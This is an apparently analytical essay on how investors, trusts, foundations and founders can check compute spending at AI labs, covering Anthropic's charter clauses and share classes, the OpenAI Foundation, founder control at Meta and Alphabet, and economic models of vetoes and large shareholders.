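Meyersson Milgrom, Milgrom and Singh (2022) argue for vetoes that cover only certain classes of decisions. An invented example shows why the class matters.

Suppose the founders of a lab propose ten very large compute contracts. Eight would each earn shareholders $2 billion. The other two would each cost shareholders $5 billion, but the founders want them because they enjoy running a bigger company. If nobody can object, shareholders gain $6 billion in total. If an investor has a veto and blocks both bad contracts and, by mistake, one good one, shareholders gain $14 billion, so the veto is worth $8 billion to them.

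The same lab makes 1,000 smaller purchases. Of these, 950 gain $10 million each and 50 lose $10 million each. A veto that stopped all the bad ones would save $500 million. But if asking for consent delays every purchase, and each delay costs $2 million, the total is $2 billion, so shareholders would be better off without the veto.

For one class of decisions, if the investor stops every harmful proposal, the average value of a veto per decision is:

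V = pL − (1 − p)eG − c

Here p is the share of proposals that would lose money, L is the average loss on those proposals, G is the average gain on the rest, e is the chance that the investor blocks a good proposal, and c is the cost of asking for approval. A veto is most useful when bad proposals are common and expensive, and there are few enough decisions to examine each one properly. Giant compute contracts seem to fit, since a lab signs only a handful and each can lose billions.

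The veto's main weakness is e. In the example, the veto is worth nothing if the investor blocks five of the eight good contracts. A careful investor would not make that many mistakes, but one with other interests might block good contracts deliberately. The NVCA's October 2025 agreement expressly allows venture funds to invest in a company's competitors, and a fund with a larger stake in a rival lab might want this one to run short of chips. An investor could also threaten to refuse a good contract unless the lab sold it cheap shares. A veto therefore protects shareholders as a whole only if its holder gains and loses roughly as they do. When several investors each hold a veto, the lab may have to bargain with all of them.

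The parties also need to know which class a decision belongs to. Fried and Reiter describe a dispute at Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever kept control of operations and finance, while a board of independent directors could override it to protect the brand's integrity and social mission. They settled their disputes privately for about twenty years. In July 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Whether to renew a licence is a commercial question, but the directors thought that selling ice cream in Israel conflicted with the company's mission. After a long public fight, Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently.

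Investors and directors at a lab could have the same argument about compute. An investor might see a compute contract as a financial commitment that needs its consent, while a director responsible for safety might see it as a decision about how powerful the next model will be. A clause based on total payments avoids some of this disagreement because everyone can check whether a contract is above the limit.

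### Anthropic's 61% clause

Before Anthropic went public, its charter of March 2025 gave investors some influence over particular decisions but not a full veto. To approve matters listed in the company's investors' rights agreement, the board could need votes in favour from either the director elected by certain preferred shareholders or at least 61% of the serving directors.

The clause limited the directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake that elects most of Anthropic's board. When the board had seven members, the trust had chosen four (57%), who could pass an ordinary motion on their own. For a listed matter, they also needed either the investors' director or a fifth vote from another director, which would bring them to 71%.

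The 61% figure may have been chosen with a smaller board in mind. *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* describes an earlier plan under which the trust would elect three of five directors, or 60%, just short of the threshold. The rule worked less consistently on boards of other sizes. If one of the three directors not chosen by the trust had left the seven-member board without being replaced, the trust's four would have made up 67% and could have approved a listed matter alone.

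Approving a listed matter took five of the seven directors, so the investors' director needed at least two others to block one. The clause was therefore much weaker than an approval right held by a single investor, but it made it harder for the trust's directors to act without anyone else's support. That could matter if they wanted to do something investors disliked, such as dismissing the chief executive.

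The clause looks fairly ordinary. The NVCA suggests in its notes that approval by a supermajority of the board could be an alternative to approval by the investors' director, and Anthropic's version allowed either. Anthropic added the clause between its 2023 and 2025 charters. The Moelis ruling, issued in that period, gave companies a reason to put special voting rules for directors in the charter, but it may not be why Anthropic added the clause.

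The charter did not list which matters needed the extra support, so whether a compute contract needed it depended on the investors' agreement. If that agreement followed the NVCA's 2024 list, unbudgeted borrowing and guarantees would have needed the support. A plain lease of computing capacity might not have, for the same reasons as the invented lease. A contract with a supplier that also owned part of Anthropic would have been more likely to need it, as a strategic relationship. The clause is therefore weak evidence that investors ever had a say over Anthropic's compute spending.

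The flotation almost certainly ended the arrangement, because the clause applied only while the preferred shareholders were entitled to elect a director. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the trust elects a majority of the listed company's board, and the founders' extra votes count in electing the rest, which leaves no obvious place for a director chosen by the preferred shareholders. This is normal when a company goes public. In the NVCA's October 2025 agreement, most of the company's promises to investors end immediately before a flotation.

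By then Anthropic had signed the agreements behind the $895.4 billion of commitments it reported in early November, so investors could decline to buy its new shares but could no longer stop the contracts. Buyers learned the size of those commitments late. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* reports that the table of contractual obligations was blank in the first confidential filing, five confidential amendments and the public prospectus of October 26. Anthropic filled it in on November 2, less than three weeks before the shares began trading.

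## Who appoints the board: trusts, foundations and founders

Outside shareholders in a listed lab usually have no veto over a compute contract, so any influence they have comes from helping to choose the directors. At Anthropic, a trust can elect and remove most of the directors, and the founders have the largest say over the remaining seats. At OpenAI, a foundation appoints the whole board. At Meta and Alphabet, the founders' shares carry enough extra votes to decide every board election.

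### What the power to appoint can do

Suppose a trust appoints four of a lab's seven directors and thinks the $50 billion lease is a mistake. The trust has no vote on the lease. It can't order its appointees to reject the lease either, because directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, whoever appointed them. Each of the four has to judge the lease from management's forecasts, and may find them convincing.

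If the other three directors support the lease, it fails only if all four of the trust's appointees oppose it. Say each has an 80% chance of doing so. If they decided independently, the chance that all four would object is:

0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

Directors discuss a contract before they vote, so their opinions tend to converge and the real chance is probably higher, though it can't exceed 80%. Appointing a majority of the board therefore gives less power than a veto.

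The trust could also replace directors who disagree with it. To stop the lease that way, it would have to hear about the deal, find new directors and seat them before the vote.

The power to appoint directors works better on decisions that a board makes repeatedly. A trust worried about overspending can pick directors who will lower the chief executive's signing limit, insist on exit clauses or hire a more cautious chief executive, each of which would affect many later contracts. Even then, the trust depends on other people to act. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that Anthropic's trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive and would have to work through the directors it elects.

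### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and investors in the November 2026 IPO could buy only Class A. The table is based on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Class | Main holders | Financial stake? | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | Yes | One per share |
| N | Strategic business partners | Yes | None, except where the law requires a vote |
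| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| F | Founder LLC, a company the seven founders formed | No | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

The trust elects four of the board's seven directors, and Class F and Class A shareholders elect the other three in a separate vote. The founders hold 50.1% of that shareholder vote, so they can fill all three seats even if every other shareholder objects. Two of the three directors are Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic had not yet named the third when it drafted the prospectus.

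*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also compares the arrangement with the one at the New York Times. The newspaper's controlling family holds most of a special class of shares that elects about 70% of its directors. The family has a financial stake in the newspaper, but Anthropic's trustees have none in Anthropic.

### The trust's majority

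The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, so its trustees serve a stated goal, not a set of beneficiaries. That goal, which is also Anthropic's, is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, while balancing the interests of shareholders and of people the company affects. Anthropic chose the first five trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive.

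The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may be among the few people outside management who can see the forecasts behind a compute contract. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as Anthropic's lawyers, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees have a broad right to request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse some requests, for example to protect confidential customer information.

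Anthropic must also notify the trust before certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business. A very large lease might qualify, but notice doesn't give the trust a right to refuse, and it may leave little time to replace directors. The charter in force in 2024 required only five calendar days' notice for a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half the votes, according to *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*.

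Anthropic did not design the trust to review spending. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the company said it did not expect the trust to intervene in its ordinary commercial strategy. It expected the trustees to focus on extreme events, for instance by making sure that leaders had reasons to test models for catastrophic risks before rushing to market. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the 2026 prospectus also gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy.

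Because the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, the trust is better suited to limiting socially excessive investment than overinvestment. The trustees can oppose a profitable but dangerous contract without giving up any money. They are less likely to resist a wasteful investment, because they would lose nothing if Anthropic wasted $5 billion, although their purpose does include shareholders' interests.

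A trust's right to elect most of the directors has no effect until the trust uses it. Anthropic's trust planned to elect its first director in September 2023, but the company did not announce the choice of Jay Kreps until May 2024. The charter at that time gave the trust the right to elect three of five directors from November 2024. According to the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston, the trust's appointees became a majority only on April 14, 2026, when Vas Narasimhan joined the board.

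By October, directors elected by Anthropic's trust no longer held a majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) listed three serving directors elected by the trust, three others and an empty trust seat. The charter then in force gave the chief executive, Dario Amodei, an extra vote to break ties. If the trust's three appointees had opposed a compute contract and the other three directors had supported it, he could have approved it with that vote. The trust could have prevented this by filling its seat.

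### The founders' 50.1%

Technology founders usually keep control through shares with ten votes each, but their voting power shrinks as the company sells more stock. If a founder has 100 such shares and the public has 600 ordinary shares with one vote each, the founder casts 1,000 of the 1,600 votes, or 62.5%. If the company then sells another 600 ordinary shares to pay for chips, the founder casts about 45% of the votes.

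Anthropic's founders do not lose voting control when the company issues more Class A shares, because the Class F share always carries 50.1% of the general votes. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* compares the plan to that of the software company Palantir, whose founders hold shares with a variable number of votes that can keep them just below half of the total. Founders who could lose control have a reason to think carefully before paying for compute with new stock. Anthropic's founders no longer have that reason, although new shares still reduce their percentage of the company's profits.

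Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority usually decides. Four founders can therefore direct 50.1% of Anthropic's general votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. If the founders can't form a majority, the share's votes generally divide in the same proportions as those of Class A shareholders, so outside investors could decide the election.

The founders also own ordinary Class A shares. Their individual holdings, as listed by Financial Express, total about 1.7 billion shares, including certain stock options and some shares that Dario Amodei votes for other people. At the offering price of $83, they were worth about $141 billion, or a little over 9% of Anthropic's expected valuation, which KSL reported as $1.5 trillion. With those shares, the founders probably cast about 55% of the general votes.

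In September 2026, shortly before its flotation, Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve new voting rights for the founders, which would reduce the shareholders' own influence. The flotation went ahead with the Class F share in place. The shareholders may have reasoned that founder control would make the company more valuable, or that they would soon be able to sell.

Strategic partners mostly hold Class N shares, which have a full financial stake but generally no vote. Google and Amazon are in this group, according to thezvi. They can't use their shares to vote against a director who favours a rival's cloud contract. When a partner sells to an unaffiliated buyer, its Class N shares generally become Class A shares and gain a vote. Such sales spread the same 49.9% of the votes over more Class A shares, so the founders keep their majority.

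Outside investors also have little say over who stands for election. Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules and does not need an independent nominating committee. It has used this exemption to give Daniela Amodei a seat on its nominating committee.

### How shareholders could end the trust's powers

Anthropic gave shareholders a way to change the trust without the trustees' consent, because it regarded the trust as an experiment. It called this a "failsafe", and the majority required was to rise as the trust gained power. Morley and colleagues describe the failsafe as protecting shareholders from the trustees' actions.

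The charter in force in 2024 gave two ways to reach the required majority from November 2025 onwards. One was approval by 85% of all the votes, leaving out non-voting preferred shares and the trust's own share. The other was separate approval by:

- 75% of the founders' voting common stock
- 50% of the Series A preferred stock, which early investors held
- 75% of the votes of the other preferred stock

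The flotation probably ended or changed the second method, since preferred shares normally become common stock when a company lists. If the 85% threshold still applies, the result depends on whether the Class F share counts towards it.

If the Class F share counts, outside investors can't end the trust's powers alone, because that takes 85% of the votes and they hold at most 49.9%. The founders couldn't do it alone either, because they would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes, some of which they already own. Any group with more than 15% of the votes, including the founders, could block an attempt to end the trust's powers.

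Outside investors have a better chance of passing a change if only Class A votes count. The founders hold a little over 9% of the company, and a somewhat larger share of the Class A votes because the partners' shares carry no Class A votes. They might need a few allies to reach the 15% that would block a change. But collecting 85% of the votes at a large listed company is very hard even without organised opposition, because many small shareholders never vote.

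The prospectus appears to have changed the rule. thezvi reads it to mean that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. That would help explain the Class E shares, which give employees a vote on certain limited matters and expire when the founders' share does. The number of Class E votes depends almost entirely on how many shares employees have pledged to charity. If this reading is right, the failsafe now depends mainly on people who work at Anthropic, and outside investors have lost much of the protection it was meant to give them.

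Employees and founders may not want what other shareholders want. Many of them own stock, so a wasteful contract would cost them money, but a bigger compute budget gives researchers more chips. They could vote to remove a trust that was trying to slow the company down, or decline to remove one that outside investors thought was refusing too many profitable contracts.

Shareholders may also need the board's help. Under the 2024 charter, changing the sections on the trust required approval from at least 75% of the directors. On a seven-member board that means six directors, including at least three of the trust's four appointees. Shareholders may be able to override the trust without those appointees' agreement, but loops found no such power in the charter of autumn 2026 and concluded that, if it exists, it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

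The trust agreement also allows the company, and groups of shareholders who have owned enough stock for long enough, to enforce the trust's terms. Investors might therefore be able to sue without a supermajority if the trustees ignored shareholders' interests altogether. They would have to show that the trustees had broken the trust's terms, which is much harder than showing that a director they appointed voted for a bad lease.

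The founders' power may end before the trust's. A founder can lose membership of Founder LLC by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Class A shareholders would then elect the minority of directors whom the trust does not choose. The board would switch to staggered three-year terms, so outside investors would need several annual meetings to fill those seats.

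### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints and can remove every director of OpenAI Group, the for-profit company that signs compute contracts. Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in a year if two-thirds of their votes support it, but the Foundation then fills the empty seats.

Investors angry about a compute contract could remove the three directors, out of nine, who had argued for it most strongly. The Foundation would choose the replacements, so all nine directors would still be its choices. The removals might make the other directors more careful, but the investors could not elect anyone who shared their view.

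Even removing directors could be hard. When OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, the Foundation owned about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. If each share outside the Foundation's stake had carried one vote, Microsoft would have had about 36% of those votes, enough to block a two-thirds majority. Later investors have reduced these percentages, but the calculation shows how a supplier that is also an investor could protect directors who approved contracts with it.

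Unlike Anthropic's trust, the Foundation has a financial stake in the company. It must spend its money on its charitable mission, and it has less to spend if OpenAI overpays for chips, so it has a stronger reason than Anthropic's trustees to oppose a wasteful contract. But it also has more to lose from refusing a profitable one, even if the resulting model would be dangerous.

In October 2025, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the board of the company it oversees, OpenAI Group. They were mostly appointing themselves, and anyone who had voted for a compute contract as a company director would later have judged that decision as a Foundation director. As part of the restructuring, OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general to add some separation between the two boards within a year.

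The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, are the main outside check on this arrangement. OpenAI restructured under agreements with them, but those agreements can change. Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to go public at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreements. So investors who can't vote out the directors might still weaken the Foundation by offering less for OpenAI's shares.

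### Guardians who do too much or too little

Fried and Reiter argue that people who appoint themselves to guard a company's mission may do too much as well as too little. Their example of doing too much is the dispute at Ben & Jerry's, where the independent directors chose their own successors and Unilever could not vote them out. Those directors decided to stop sales by the Israeli licensee, which served one small market, but Unilever as a whole bore the cost when several American states' pension funds sold its securities in response.

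Suppose an AI lab's trust-appointed directors refuse a compute lease with an expected gain of $8 billion because they think a larger model would be unsafe. The public may gain much more than shareholders lose if the directors are right, but if they are wrong, shareholders lose the $8 billion and can't easily replace either the directors or the trustees who chose them. The trustees would lose no money either way, so they have little financial reason to check whether the safety concern was sound.

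Anthropic and OpenAI had both given control of the board to guardians with a mission, but Fried and Reiter preferred Anthropic's structure because a supermajority of investors could end the trust's powers. They wrote before the flotation. If outside investors now need the founders' support to do this, or have no part in it, the two labs differ much less. Anthropic's founders might step in if the trust went too far, but they also run the company, so they would be judging a body meant to oversee them.

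*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, raises the opposite worry, that the guardians will gradually give way to the pursuit of profit. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales had used "amoral drift" to describe what can happen when a company with many conscientious shareholders receives a takeover bid. A bidder who plans to pollute can afford to pay slightly more for the shares. Each small shareholder might prefer a clean company but thinks that one sale won't affect the outcome, so enough of them sell and the company starts to pollute.

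A trust or foundation blocks that kind of takeover because it doesn't have to sell its voting rights. But a lab still needs money from investors and work from employees, many of whom own shares. Both groups can threaten to leave if the guardians put the mission ahead of profit. The note's main example is OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023 and soon took him back.

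Compute contracts can make this pressure worse. A lab that owes tens of billions of dollars in the coming year needs revenue to pay the bill. Directors who could once choose caution over growth may find that caution now threatens the company's survival. Guardians who care about safety therefore have a reason to examine a compute contract before the lab signs it, even if they consider it a commercial matter.

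Anthropic's record so far fits the second worry, that trustees are too passive, somewhat better. The trust took well over a year to appoint a board majority after gaining the right to one, then lost the majority for a time because a seat was empty. thezvi regards the trust as a body for good governance more than for AI safety. Its current trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. None of this proves that the trustees are too passive, since directors can influence management privately. But the trust is not publicly known to have replaced a director over a compute contract.

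The founders could also restrain spending without the trust. Anthropic told investors that it had chosen not to develop image and video generation models, although they were commercially attractive, so that it could use its compute for research and safety instead. That decision gave up possible revenue but did not reduce the company's total demand for chips.

### Founders at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

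Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, has about 61% of its votes and about 13% of its shares, according to the company's 2025 proxy statement. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together have just over half of its votes. Elon Musk had about 42% of SpaceX's shares and 79% of its votes before the company went public in 2026, according to regulatory filings. The Straits Times reports that the listing again concentrated power with Musk.

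These founders have more control over their boards than Anthropic's founders do. Zuckerberg alone can elect or remove every Meta director. Page and Brin each have less than half of Alphabet's votes, so outside shareholders could affect the result if the two disagreed. At all three companies, the founders have enough votes that outside shareholders can't threaten to replace directors over a large purchase.

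Meta's capital spending was about $72 billion in 2025 and Alphabet's was about $91 billion. Early in 2026, Meta forecast $115 billion to $135 billion for the year and Alphabet forecast $175 billion to $185 billion. Much of this money goes to data centres and chips, which the companies own and can use for their older businesses as well as for AI.

Founder control makes overinvestment more likely when a founder has many more votes than shares. A controller who owns a fraction c of the company gains personally from a bad investment if:

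B > cL

Here B is the controller's private benefit and L is the total loss to shareholders. With 13% of the shares, Zuckerberg would bear $650 million of a $5 billion loss. Each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 1.3% of the company and would bear about $67 million. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Someone who badly wants to build the most capable AI model might accept losses this large.

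Outside shareholders can still apply pressure by selling. In October 2022, Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital owned Meta stock, published a letter asking Meta to cut staff by 20%, reduce capital spending by at least $5 billion a year and limit virtual reality spending to $5 billion a year. Meta's shares fell by about a quarter three days later, after the company reported its results. In November it announced 11,000 job cuts, and its capital spending in 2023 was about $28 billion, below the $34 billion to $39 billion it had first forecast.

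Zuckerberg kept spending on virtual reality, the project he cared about most. Reality Labs, the division responsible for it, lost $13.7 billion in 2022, $16.1 billion in 2023 and $17.7 billion in 2024. The falling share price and Gerstner's letter may have helped change the rest of the budget, although advertising sales were also weak in 2022. Without a right to approve spending, Gerstner could not block further investment in Reality Labs and could only argue against it or sell his shares.

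Ignoring outside shareholders can be expensive in other ways. Meta spent years resisting activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it.

Research on American companies with unequal voting shares generally supports the concern about wasted money. Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, found that as the gap between insiders' votes and their financial stake widened, capital spending added less to shareholder value, chief executives received more pay and acquisitions were more likely to destroy value. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010), in *Extreme Governance*, found that companies were worth more when insiders had a larger financial stake and less when they had more votes.

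These studies mostly cover companies from the 1990s and early 2000s, including many family-controlled media businesses, so they are an imperfect guide to AI labs. Companies also choose their own share structures, and founders who plan risky projects may be more likely to insist on extra votes. In that case, the votes would not be the sole cause of poor returns.

Founder control may also be useful for a while, since a founder who can't be voted out can keep paying for a project that takes years to succeed. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, by Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, found that companies with unequal votes tended to be worth more than similar companies without them when they went public, but that this advantage disappeared over the following years. This is a reason to end founders' extra votes after a fixed period. Anthropic's Class F share has no fixed end date, and it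 can last as long as at least three founders or their successors remain eligible to vote it.

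## Why several large holders might restrain overinvestment

A founder who controls a lab but owns little of it can gain from a contract that costs shareholders money. Other large holders would bear much of that loss, and one with an approval right could refuse to accept it. The argument that several large holders moderate overinvestment rests on four premises:

- Whoever controls the company gains privately from making it bigger.
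- The other large holders lose money when the company overinvests.
- Those holders can block the investment.
- The controller can't simply pay them to agree.

Economists developed the argument mainly for companies with a few owners and no ready market for their shares, so it fits a private lab better than a listed one.

### A bad project with two large owners

Suppose a project would lose shareholders $20 million in total but give the controlling shareholder a private gain worth $15 million, perhaps from the prestige of running the largest lab. The controlling shareholder owns 40% of the company, so it bears $8 million of the loss, comes out $7 million ahead and proceeds.

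If a second holder owns 30% of the shares and has an approval right, it will veto the project because it would lose 6. Small shareholders own the remaining 30% and have no say, but the veto saves them 6 as well.

The controller may still be able to pay the second holder to agree. The controller gains 7 from the project and the second holder loses 6, so any payment between 6 and 7 leaves both better off. Together they own 70% of the company, so they bear 14 of the loss and gain 15, for a net gain of 1. If they agree on a payment, the project goes ahead and the small shareholders lose 6.

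If the second holder owns 40%, it loses 8 from the investment, more than the 7 the controller can offer for its support. Together they own 80% and bear 16 of the loss, which is 1 more than they gain, so they stop the investment.

Two holders who bargain successfully will approve a bad project if:

B > sL

As before, B is the controller's private gain and L is the total loss to shareholders; s is the two holders' joint stake. In the example, the two holders stop the investment only if together they own more than 75% of the company. If they own less, the veto protects small shareholders only if the bargaining fails.

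### Why bargaining might fail

In *Sharing of Control as a Corporate Governance Mechanism*, Gomes and Novaes (2001) model a company controlled by several large shareholders, each of whom can veto its decisions. Disagreements among these shareholders stop some projects that would benefit them as a group but cost small shareholders more than the group gains.

Two investors can miss a deal that benefits both. An investor with a veto is in effect selling its consent, so the deal can fail for the same reason a sale can. *Multiple Large Shareholders in Corporate Governance*, an earlier version of the paper, cites a 1983 proof by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite. They showed that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and a sale may or may not be worthwhile, no bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile sale without an outside subsidy.

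Suppose the second holder, with 30%, can't tell whether the controller's private gain is 15 or 25, and thinks the two equally likely. The controller would pay up to 7 in the first case and up to 17 in the second. If the holder asks for 7, the controller always agrees and the holder ends up 1 ahead. If the holder asks for 17, the controller agrees only half the time, but the holder then ends up 11 ahead, for an average of 5.5. A holder who can make only one final offer will therefore ask for 17. The veto then stops the project if the controller's gain is 15, but not if it is 25, when the controller wants the project more.

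Gomes and Novaes predict that sharing control is more likely to be worthwhile when overinvestment is a serious problem, when outsiders find it hard to verify the company's cash flows, and when the company needs a lot of finance. If the controller is rarely tempted to overinvest, a veto mostly obstructs good investments. If outsiders can easily check where the money went, they can rely more on contracts and courts. A founder who needs a lot of money usually has to sell much of the company, and so bears less of any loss.

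Frontier labs clearly need a lot of finance. Their cash flows are also partly hard to verify. For example, Anthropic does not disclose how it divides its chips between research and customers. But it is disputed whether labs have a serious overinvestment problem, so the model can't be used to decide whether a lab should share control.

### Good projects that a veto stops

The same veto can destroy value. Suppose a project would earn shareholders 20 but cost the 30% holder 10 in a rival business it owns. The holder's share of the gain would be 6, leaving it 4 worse off. It therefore vetoes the project, even though the project would create 10 in total.

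The controller gains 8 from this project through its 40% stake, so it could pay the second holder between 4 and 8 to consent. That side payment would let a good project go ahead, whereas the earlier one let a bad project go ahead. Small shareholders would like bargaining to succeed only when the project is good, but a lab can't easily arrange that.

Modest obstacles to bargaining might lead the two holders to drop the bad project but still rescue the good one. Together they gain 1 from the bad project and 4 from the good one, so if reaching a deal costs them 2 in legal fees and management time, only the good project is worth a deal. This depends on their owning most of the company. With a joint stake of 50%, they would gain 5 from the bad project and would make the deal despite the cost.

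A veto can also stop good projects before anyone proposes them. Suppose the two holders would split their joint gain of 4 from the good project equally, so the controller pays 6 for consent and keeps 2. If the controller must first spend 3 of its own money and effort preparing the proposal, it will end up 1 behind, and if it foresees this, it won't start. Economists call the second holder's demand hold-up, and the result is underinvestment. Outsiders would see no veto in such cases, so a lab whose investors never refuse anything may still be losing good projects.

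Contracts can reduce hold-up, in which one party extracts money from the others after they have invested. Chemla, Habib and Ljungqvist (2015) argue that several common clauses in shareholder agreements do this, including options to buy or sell shares and drag-along rights, which let one holder make the others join a sale. In their account, this protection encourages the parties to invest early.

Each additional veto makes it more likely that harmful projects are blocked, but also that good ones are. According to Gutiérrez and Tribó (2004), in *Private benefits extraction in closely-held corporations*, the benefit of blocking harmful projects outweighs the harm of blocking good ones in Gomes and Novaes's model when a few holders share control, but not when many do. To see why, suppose each holder independently blocks 60% of bad projects and, by mistake or out of self-interest, 10% of good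 ones.

| Holders with a veto | Bad projects blocked | Good projects blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 19% |
| 3 | 94% | 27% |
| 4 | 97% | 34% |

The fourth holder stops few bad projects that the other three would have missed, but blocks a tenth of the good ones they approve. Three vetoes are best if good and bad projects are equally common and equally large, but one is best if good projects are four times as common.

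### Majority votes and the cheapest ally

Many large holders have votes but no veto, so they can stop a project only by outvoting its supporters. *The Balance of Power in Closely Held Corporations* (Bennedsen and Wolfenzon, 1999) models a company whose founder spreads the votes so that no shareholder can win alone and shareholders have to form a coalition. The coalition bears its members' combined share of any loss, so it chooses better projects than any member would alone, just as the holders with 80% did.

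But the members of a controlling coalition do best with the smallest combined stake that still wins the vote, because they share the private gain among themselves while outside shareholders bear part of the loss. Suppose four shareholders own 40%, 30%, 15% and 15%, and vote on a project that loses 20 and brings the coalition a private gain of 15. The two largest holders together would bear 14 of the loss and come out 1 ahead. The 40% holder and one of the 15% holders also have a majority, but they would bear only 11 and come out 4 ahead. They can therefore outvote the 30% holder, who could have vetoed the project with an approval right.

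A larger number of equal holders can make this worse. If three shareholders own a third each, any two have a majority and bear 67% of a loss. If seven own a seventh each, any four have a majority and bear 57%. With a private gain of 12 instead of 15, the three-owner company would reject the project and the seven-owner company would accept it. Bennedsen and Wolfenzon conclude that a company does best with either one dominant shareholder or several of equal size, and that efficiency falls as the number of significant shareholders rises.

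They also find that one vote per share improves efficiency, because it keeps votes proportional to losses. Anthropic is far from that rule. Its founders probably cast about 55% of the general votes but own a little over 9% of the company, so they could win a general vote on their own while bearing less than 2 of a loss of 20.

Competition between large holders can help small shareholders in another way. In a model by Francis Bloch and Ulrich Hege, which Gutiérrez and Tribó summarise, two large holders compete for small shareholders' votes by promising to take fewer private benefits. Small shareholders do best when the two are closely matched, which can't happen where founders already have a majority of the votes, as at Meta.

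### Private gain or honest optimism

Founders of AI labs probably gain from size in ways that other shareholders don't. Pargendler (2021) discusses the legal scholar Ronald Gilson's argument that prestige and other non-financial benefits help explain why controlling shareholders are common in some countries and industries. A founder can't transfer part of that prestige to another investor and must offer something else, such as cash, in return for consent. This makes a side payment somewhat harder to arrange.

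Some benefits of control are easier to share than others. Gutiérrez and Tribó cite research showing that buyers pay extra even for stakes of about 25%, which may be too small for control, and infer that several large holders can divide the benefits.

A more serious problem for the argument is that a lab's leaders may overinvest without any selfish motive, because they are too optimistic. The $50 billion lease in the invented example loses an average of $1 billion if the chance of strong demand is 0.4. If the founders and the investor with a veto both put that chance at 0.5, they expect a gain of $7.5 billion and both approve the lease. Investors who have just bought shares at a high price are likely to share the founders' optimism.

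An investor may also be relying on the controller's forecast. Khoo's *Voting Rules and the Price of Peace* models a controlling shareholder who exaggerates a deal's quality to win approval from minority shareholders. If they later sue, the controller has to win a second vote to settle, and a bigger exaggeration makes that vote more expensive to win. When both votes use the same threshold, raising it discourages exaggeration. A lab's investors would have much less protection if they approved a contract once and could not later challenge what management had told them.

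Meyersson Milgrom and colleagues, in *When Should Control Be Shared*, find that sharing control is more likely to make sense when the parties are about equally well informed, because they can then bargain to efficient decisions. This is in tension with Gomes and Novaes, whose argument depends on bargaining failing. The two models differ partly in who is left out of the bargaining. Successful bargaining is good if it includes everyone affected, but small shareholders who are left out are probably safest when the veto holder knows a lot about the project and little about how much the controller wants it.

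Adding a large holder can also increase spending. In *Corporate Control and Multiple Large Shareholders* (2009), a second large holder moves the company's investment policy closer to what small shareholders want. This means more investment if the dominant owner is more cautious than small shareholders are, for instance because most of its wealth is in one company.

### Who pays for the scrutiny

Even an investor who would lose money on a bad contract may not spend enough to find out that it is bad. *Blockholders*, a survey of research on large shareholders, gives the basic condition. A holder intervenes only if:

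c ≤ αΔ

Here c is the cost of intervening, α is the holder's share of the company and Δ is the value that intervening adds. The holder pays the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit, so it intervenes too little. Economists call this free-riding because the other shareholders benefit without paying.

Suppose a careful study of a compute contract costs $10 million and has a 10% chance of preventing a $5 billion loss. The expected benefit is $500 million, so an investor must own at least 2% of the lab for the study to be worth paying for alone. If the lab is worth $1.5 trillion, that stake is worth $30 billion. Three investors with 1% each would all decline to pay for the study alone, although together they would gain $15 million from it, more than it costs.

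Splitting a large stake among several investors weakens scrutiny unless they share the cost of monitoring. Weaker scrutiny can be an advantage if a single investor would otherwise interfere too much. In a model by Marco Pagano and Ailsa Röell, summarised by Gutiérrez and Tribó, a very large shareholder monitors more than is good for the company, and splitting its stake reduces monitoring to a better level.

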